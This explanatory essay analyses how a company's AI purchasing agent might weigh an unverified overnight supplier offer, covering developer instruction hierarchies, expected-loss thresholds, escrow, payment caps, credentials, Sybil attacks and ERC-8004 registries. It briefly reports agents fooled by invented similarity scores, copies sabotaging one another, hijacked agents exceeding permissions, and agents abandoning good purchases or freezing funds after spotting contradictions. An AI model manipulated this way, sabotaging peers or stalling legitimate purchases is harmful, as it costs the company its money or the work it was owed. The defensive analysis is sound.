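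The models were poor at judging whether a similarity score was meaningful. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku cooperated even when the score came from comparing random coin tosses or dice rolls. When models judged similarity themselves by reading another model's answers and reasoning, they gave high scores even on a difficult exam where the two models' answers mostly differed. Kundu and colleagues warn that somebody could manipulate agents with invented scores. A fraudster's agent could try something similar by claiming to run the same model as the buyer's agent.

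In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) truthfully told four older models that they were playing a game against themselves. Whether this made the models cooperate more or less depended on their instructions.

Copies can also have conflicting instructions, as the three agents that sabotaged each other in Anthropic's experiment did.

Similarity between agents helps most when they need to make the same choice. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that knowing they were copies helped models in games where they gained by matching each other. That knowledge could hurt them in games where they needed to choose differently, because copies tend to reason their way to the same choice. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their version of a project the same name. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes, so if a fraudulent offer convinces a buyer's agent, a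 second opinion from another copy will probably add little.

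## Deciding what to do when credentials are missing or incomplete

The overnight offer comes with few credentials, but the model behind the buyer's agent may still tend to treat it as genuine. The agent's response depends partly on how the model's developer trained it to treat other agents and partly on the limits its operator has set.

### Developers' rules for dealing with other agents

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is a long description of how Anthropic's Claude models should behave, and Anthropic trains the models on it. The January 2026 text appears to be the latest version. It distinguishes principals, whose instructions Claude should act on, from everyone else in a conversation. If the purchasing agent ran on Claude, the supplier's agent would be a non-principal agent. The constitution gives a very similar example, in which Claude negotiates for one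 person with an AI agent that represents another.

Claude should treat instructions from an agent with missing or incomplete credentials as information. If a supplier's agent writes "send the deposit now", Claude learns what the supplier wants but still follows its own company's instructions. Claude should be courteous to agents that are courteous in return, and it may become suspicious of one that is clearly adversarial or acting with ill intent. But it shouldn't confuse courtesy with trust, because a competent fraudster will also be polite to get the deposit.

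The same rule applies among copies of Claude. When one copy gives work to others, it acts as their operator or user, so they should follow its instructions. The copy that assigned the work treats their results as information, not as instructions. This makes sense because copies with the same weights may have read different things.

Askell and colleagues also want Claude to be more careful with unverified claims of authority that would loosen its limits than with ones that would tighten them. Suppose the purchasing agent gets a message, apparently from its finance department, that changes its spending limit. It can accept a cut from $20,000 to $10,000 without much checking, but it needs proof before accepting an increase to $40,000. A false request for caution can still do some damage, for example if a competitor uses it to block a purchase, but the company can usually recover from a blocked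 purchase more easily than from a stolen payment.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. The new version is built around five values, including faithfulness to human intent (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the ranking of instructions essentially unchanged. In an earlier version, OpenAI (2025) ranked its own fixed rules first, followed by instructions from OpenAI, then the application's developer, then the user. Tool results and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it.

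This works only if the operator's software labels messages correctly. OpenAI's format lets developers use the user role as a catch-all for data. If the buyer's software passes the supplier's messages to the model as plain user messages, the model may give a stranger the same authority as its own user.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules differ most in how they treat the other agent. Anthropic treats it as a party to the conversation and sets standards for how courteous or suspicious its model should be toward it. OpenAI mostly treats it as a source of text and a possible risk. Under OpenAI's rules, the model should judge whether the other agent is trustworthy before using a tool, and be wary if that agent asks for information the task doesn't require. Mowshowitz describes a broader contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character.

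OpenAI is also more specific about delegation. Under its 2025 text, the model must agree on a scope with the user, which can include a maximum cost and must include a stopping time. Any sub-agent or third party given part of the work must stay within that scope and obey orders to stop. The 2026 revision adds that the model should not get around a restriction by delegating. However, it changed the fixed rule on controlling side effects into a default that users can explicitly override, so a careless user could switch off some of the caution that protects the company's money.

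Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as described. Their rules also explain whom an agent should obey more clearly than they explain whom it should believe. Neither company specifies how much evidence an agent needs before it pays $10,000 because of a claim like "The offer ends within the hour," so the operator has to decide.

### Options short of full trust

The buyer's agent has several options between ignoring the offer and paying in advance. They are listed roughly in order of how much risk each poses to the company, except for asking a human, which the agent can do at any point.

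1. Refuse. The company loses only the saving it would have made if the offer was genuine. But an agent that refuses every stranger will never find a new supplier, and Askell and colleagues remind Claude that being unhelpful is never automatically safe.
2. Ask for evidence. The agent can request a signed quote, a credential that names the company, or confirmation from an address it found independently. An honest wholesaler that lacks one of these can often offer another. If the supplier's agent answers only by repeating the deadline, that is a reason for more suspicion.
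3. Buy only what it can check on delivery. The company could pay for the servers after an employee has unpacked and started them. For code, the agent can run its own tests before paying, and for a known file it can compare hashes. This doesn't work for a market forecast, whose quality may only become clear months later.
4. Start small. The agent orders one server and places a larger order if it arrives.
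5. Use escrow or a deposit. In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's money and releases it after delivery. The supplier could also lodge a deposit of its own, which the buyer receives if the servers never come.
6. Ask a human. An employee can phone the wholesaler, recognise an old business contact or decide to accept the risk.

Escrow only helps if the escrow service is honest, so the buyer's agent should choose one from its operator's list and never follow a link from the supplier. The parties also need exact rules for releasing the money, or a dispute over tracking numbers could freeze it indefinitely. The supplier takes on some risk as well, because a dishonest buyer could deny that the servers arrived.

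Asking a human too often leads to the consent fatigue that NIST describes, and OpenAI's 2025 text also warns against this. Here the human is asleep, so asking means waiting until morning and perhaps losing the offer.

### How sure the buyer's agent has to be

A standard calculation from decision theory shows how these options compare. Let p be the probability that the supplier is honest, G the gain if it is, and L the loss if it isn't. Dealing is better than refusing on average if

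p × G − (1 − p) × L > 0

which is the same as

p > L / (G + L)

Suppose the offer would save the company $200 compared with its usual supplier, but the supplier's agent now asks for $10,000 of the $18,000 in advance. The required probability is 10,000 / 10,200, or about 98%. If escrow cuts the possible loss to $200, mostly from delay, the required probability falls to 200 / 400, or 50%.

The table shows the results for several ways of dealing, assuming a 90% chance that the supplier is honest.

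| Way of dealing | Gain if honest | Loss if dishonest | Honesty required | Average result at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | None | $0 |
| $10,000 in advance | $200 | $10,000 | 98.0% | −$820 |
| $3,600 in advance | $200 | $3,600 | 94.7% | −$180 |
| One server, $1,000 in advance | $20 | $1,000 | 98.0% | −$82 |
| Escrow, supplier pays the fee | $200 | $200 | 50.0% | +$160 |
| Escrow, buyer pays a $100 fee | $100 | $300 | 75.0% | +$60 |

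Ordering one server requires the same confidence as ordering ten, because the gain and the loss are both a tenth as large. The trial order is a losing deal on its own, so the company is in effect paying $82 for information.

A successful trial order may be weak evidence that a supplier is honest. If 90% of suppliers are honest, there are nine honest suppliers for every dishonest one, but a $10,000 advance is justified only when that ratio is above 50 to one. If every honest supplier delivers the trial server, the ratio rises above 50 only if fewer than 18% of the dishonest ones deliver it too. A patient fraudster has a good reason to deliver, since the buyer pays for that server anyway and may then send $10,000 for the next ten. Increasing order sizes gradually protects the buyer better than placing one small order followed by a large one.

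Nobody knows p precisely for a stranger, and a language model's guess may be poor. The operator can still use the ratio of L to G to work out how low p must be. With a $10,000 advance, it takes the profit from 50 honest deals to cover one fraud, so the company would need some reason to expect fewer than one fraud in 51 such deals, which few companies have for unsolicited overnight offers.

A fraudster can also manipulate the calculation by offering a larger discount. If the apparent saving is $2,000, the required probability falls to 83%. But an unusually good price from an unknown seller is evidence of fraud, so an agent that raises G should also lower p. Otherwise it will rate the most suspicious offers as the most attractive.

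Waiting looks much better once the company has estimated these amounts. If the deadline is real, waiting until morning costs at most the $200 saving. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the supplier is honest, and an employee can find out for certain at a cost of $20. The check is worth it if there is at least an 11% chance that the offer will still be open, because 0.11 × 0.9 × $200 is about $20.

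### Limits on the payment itself

Escrow is one way to reduce the loss without learning anything about the supplier. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for senior leaders by a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, recommends that organisations check whatever evidence an agent presents and also limit the action itself. Loosemore's other safeguards are a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the person concerned, a receipt and a way to undo the result.

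The briefing is mainly about consumers' agents dealing with public services and businesses, but Loosemore thinks much of it also holds between businesses. The purchasing company could apply all four limits to its own agent:

- A cap on each payment to a new supplier, and another on all such payments in one night. Without the second cap, 30 fraudulent offers at $1,000 each could cost $30,000.
- Fresh confirmation before the first payment to any account. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports a similar example from OpenAI's new rules, in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed.
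- A receipt that records the terms, the account and the evidence the agent relied on, so that an employee can challenge the payment in the morning.
- A way to undo the payment. Bank transfers are often hard to recover, but the company's system can hold any payment to a stranger until 9 a.m. and let an employee cancel it before then.

These limits should run in ordinary software outside the model. Loosemore points out that a hijacked agent won't stay within its permission the way a well-behaved one does. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* also advises that application code check every tool call against the user's authorisation, and recommends mandatory human approval for all payments. Mandatory approval would protect the company from the overnight offer, but would also stop the agent from reordering cables on its own from a supplier the company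 has used for ten years. A cap that varies with the supplier's history seems more practical.

Loosemore's briefing is inconsistent about agents without credentials. Its diagram of the checks includes the rule "No signature, no entry", but in the text Loosemore expects many agents to show no evidence at all and relies on limits to keep those cases safe. The text is more realistic because some agents work through the customer's own browser. The service may then receive the same cookies and device signals as it would from the customer, so it may not know there is an unsigned agent to refuse.

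### What each credential would change

*Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) compares using the web's new identity systems for agents to knowing who is at the door but not whether to open it. A credential helps an agent decide whether to trust a supplier only if it makes it more likely that the supplier is honest or reduces the loss if the supplier is dishonest.

A piece of evidence raises the probability that a supplier is honest more when honest suppliers can present it much more often than dishonest ones. The percentages below are invented to illustrate the calculation, which again starts at 90%, or nine honest suppliers for each dishonest one.

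| Evidence | Honest suppliers that have it | Dishonest suppliers that have it | Probability of honesty afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid signed card on the domain the sender gave | 90% | 80% | 91.0% |
| Proof of which model or program it runs | 5% | 5% | 90.0% |
| Outside safety test | 30% | 15% | 94.7% |
| Credential naming a registered company | 60% | 20% | 96.4% |
| Offer confirmed at a domain found independently | 90% | 3% | 99.6% |

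The company credential raises the ratio of honest to dishonest suppliers from 9 to 9 × 60/20 = 27, so the probability that the supplier is honest is 27/28, or 96.4%. Only the call-back passes the 98% threshold by itself. It is also one of the easiest checks, which is a good reason to do it before asking for anything more elaborate.

The company credential can also reduce the loss. If the wholesaler is a solvent company in the buyer's own country, the buyer might expect to recover half its money on average. L then falls to $5,000 and the required probability to 96.2%, just below the 96.4% probability with the credential. The advance payment is now worth making by this calculation, but the average profit is only about $14. A delegation credential showing that the agent may take deposits can also reduce the loss, because it makes the deal harder for the wholesaler to deny afterwards.

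Evidence about the model or program would matter more if the buyer were paying for analysis, or if an attested program held the deposit.

The buyer's agent should be careful about combining results, because they may not be independent. If the company credential and the safety test were independent, together they would raise the ratio to 9 × 3 × 2 = 54, enough to pass the threshold. But a fraudster with the money to register a company can probably also buy an easy test, so the second credential adds less evidence than it would on its own. Similarly, ten documents that all depend on the same key or issuer may provide little more evidence than one.

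### When credentials disagree

Suppose a wholesaler has authorised its sales agent to take deposits of up to $4,000, and the agent shows that credential while asking for $10,000. The buyer's agent should apply the $4,000 limit. If the credential is out of date, the buyer loses some time while the wholesaler issues a new one. If the sales agent has been hijacked or has exceeded its authority, a buyer who pays the $10,000 could lose it. Anthropic is willing to accept unverified requests for more caution because of a similar asymmetry.

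The buyer's agent should treat a revoked credential as if it didn't exist, however many other documents still refer to it, because the issuer's latest statement replaces its earlier ones. It should also treat an invalid signature as a missing one. A good safety test result can't make up for this, because without a valid signature the buyer has no evidence that the result belongs to this agent.

Two valid credentials sometimes name different companies. For example, the domain may belong to the wholesaler while the bank account belongs to a firm the buyer has never heard of. The wholesaler may be using a parent company's account or a payment service, or a fraudster may have broken into its email. The supplier's agent will have an explanation either way, so the buyer's agent should ask the wholesaler through a contact it already had or found independently.

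The agent can resolve other apparent conflicts by checking what each source measured. A wholesaler might have an excellent security certificate and a long record of late deliveries. Both can be accurate, but the late deliveries matter more for this purchase.

The operator should decide in advance what the agent does when it can't resolve a conflict between documents. In the experiments on mixed teams of agents, models often noticed a contradiction and then gave up on a good purchase or held money indefinitely. A fixed rule, such as "make no payment, keep the offer open if possible and notify an employee", avoids both outcomes and keeps the agent from paying on the basis of whichever document is more convenient.

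### Track records

A supplier without formal credentials may still have a track record. If 200 earlier customers received their servers, the buyer's agent has evidence of how the supplier behaves, which most credentials don't provide. A good record also gives the supplier a reason not to cheat, because cheating could damage it. But a record is useful only if the customers were real and the supplier can't easily abandon a bad one.

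*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examines how one attacker can pose as many computers in a peer-to-peer network, where computers store copies of one another's data without a central authority. A file may appear to be spread across ten independent machines when one attacker controls all ten. Fake reviews of a wholesaler work the same way, because the buyer's agent treats 200 names as 200 customers.

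One defence is to make every identity prove that it has some resource, for example by solving a hard puzzle. Douceur showed that an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can support about ρ identities. If the network must admit an old laptop, an attacker with a thousand times its computing power can pass as about a thousand participants. All identities must solve their puzzles at the same time, because an attacker who can solve them one after another can create unlimited identities.

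Another defence is to accept newcomers that existing members vouch for. If q recommendations are enough, an attacker who gets q identities accepted can use them to vouch for as many more as it likes. Douceur concluded that without a central authority, these attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. The buyer's agent should therefore count only reviews from customers whose identities it has an independent reason to accept.

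Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied what happens when people can discard a bad record. In their model, players meet different partners over many rounds, can cheat them, and can freely return under a new name. Nobody can tell a returning cheat from an honest newcomer, so established players treat all newcomers badly, including the honest ones, until they have "paid their dues". They showed that no stable arrangement does substantially better than this when players can change names freely.

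The cost of starting again under a new name limits how much a supplier's good record can protect a buyer. Suppose a wholesaler earns $150 on each order with its good record, but would earn only $50 on each of its first 20 orders under a new name. Starting again would cost it 20 × $100 = $2,000, so its record is a reasonable deterrent against stealing a $1,000 advance but not against stealing $10,000. The buyer's agent should compare the amount it could lose with what the supplier would lose by starting again, which a five-star average doesn't show.

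One remedy is an entry fee, which makes a new name expensive but also keeps out honest people with little money. Friedman and Resnick proposed instead that an intermediary give each person one pseudonym per marketplace and never replace it. With suitable cryptography, even the intermediary can't connect the pseudonym to the person. This would prevent fresh starts without publishing names, but somebody still has to check that each applicant is a different person. Douceur's result suggests that this check is unavoidable.

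An operator can replace the model behind an AI agent overnight, which makes the agent's past record less useful for predicting its behavior. If a wholesaler replaces its sales agent after two hundred good deliveries, those deliveries are still some evidence of how well its warehouse works, but they are weaker evidence of how the new agent will negotiate. Records are therefore more useful when they are attached to a legally identified operator and show when the agent changed.

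### The ERC-8004 registries

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for publishing agents' identities and records on Ethereum, a public blockchain. De Rossi, Crapis and colleagues (2025), whose employers include the Ethereum Foundation and Google, designed it for agents that have no existing relationship. An identity registry gives each agent a permanent number and a link to a file describing it, a reputation registry stores client feedback, and a validation registry stores the results of checks by third parties, such as someone who reran the agent's computation.

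The buyer's agent could look up the wholesaler's number, read the feedback and see which accounts left it. No single company can quietly delete a bad review, and every program reads the same data. These are improvements over ratings on a supplier's own website.

But the registries don't prevent Sybil attacks. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone with an account can leave feedback. The standard stops owners from reviewing their own agents, but they can open other accounts for little more than the transaction fees. According to the specification, fake accounts can inflate an agent's reputation. The main defence is that a program requesting a summary has to list the reviewers whose feedback should count. This is consistent with Douceur's result, but it leaves the hardest part, deciding which reviewers to trust, to whoever requests the summary. A buyer's agent that has never traded in this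 market has no such list and would need to get one from someone it trusts.

A supplier with bad feedback can just as easily register again under a new number and account. The old record stays on the blockchain, but nothing has to connect it to the new one. Registrations are also transferable tokens, so a fraudster could buy a number with years of good feedback. The blockchain records every transfer, so the buyer's agent can at least detect a sale, and it should give little weight to feedback from before the latest transfer.

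The number of registered agents is a poor measure of how useful the registries are, because one operator can create thousands of entries, and an entry may describe an agent that has never completed a job. Better measures would be how many agents have reviews from several established, unrelated clients, and how many of those reviews concern a payment that took place. For the overnight offer, the buyer's agent needs only the number of reviews of this wholesaler from companies it already recognises. If there are none, a thousand reviews from other companies shouldn't change its decision much.

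The validation registry could make cheating more expensive if the parties who check agents lose money for false reports, but the standard leaves such penalties to other systems. An agent could also link its number to a web domain or legal identity, which would make its record harder to abandon. But the protection would then come mainly from the domain or identity check, and the blockchain would be a shared place to store the results.

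### What strict rules cost honest suppliers

Demanding credentials shuts out some suppliers who have done nothing wrong. A private seller may not want to publish a legal name. A developer who runs an open-source agent at home may have no issuer to apply to. A small company may find an issuer but be unable to justify the price. A $5,000 annual audit adds $100 to each order for a supplier with 50 orders a year, and ten cents for one with 50,000. If every buyer's agent requires the audit, large suppliers gain an advantage that has little to do with their honesty.

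Strict requirements can also lead agents to conceal that they are agents. If a service blocks agents that identify themselves but lack full credentials, their users have a reason to let them work through an ordinary browser instead. The service then deals with the same agents but knows less about them.

Leniency is also risky because an agent can repeat a mistake many more times than a person would. An employee who falls for a fake wholesaler usually does so once, while an agent could fall for the same trick 40 times overnight, and copies of its model at other companies may fall for it too. Fraudsters will look for the most lenient agents, so a company that relaxes its rules to be fair to strangers may attract more dishonest ones. And if no buyer insists on credentials, honest suppliers have little reason to pay for them.

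How unfair it is to refuse every supplier without a credential depends on how common the credential is. Suppose 90% of suppliers are honest, and 5% of honest suppliers have the credential, compared with 1% of dishonest ones. A supplier without it is still 89.6% likely to be honest, so refusing it for that reason alone makes little sense. If the credential spreads to 95% of honest suppliers and 20% of dishonest ones, that figure falls to 36%, which gives the buyer a good statistical reason to be suspicious. The few honest suppliers who can't get the credential are then much worse off than before. Signed cards and agent IDs are probably still closer to the first situation.

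The objection is strongest against refusing to deal at all and much weaker against limiting exposure. An uncredentialed wholesaler can answer questions, send a quote and sell through escrow without anyone taking much of a risk. However, it receives its money later. At an interest rate of 10% a year, waiting 30 days for $10,000 costs about $82, plus any escrow fee. That is a real disadvantage for a small firm, but it can still make the sale and work out when a credential would be cheaper.

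For a $10,000 advance to a stranger, the case for strictness is better. The buyer would be lending money, and banks also make small businesses show who they are before lending to them. Buyers can reduce the unfairness by accepting several kinds of evidence available even to firms that have never heard of agent credentials, such as a call-back to a listed phone number, a reference from a known customer or a deposit from the supplier.
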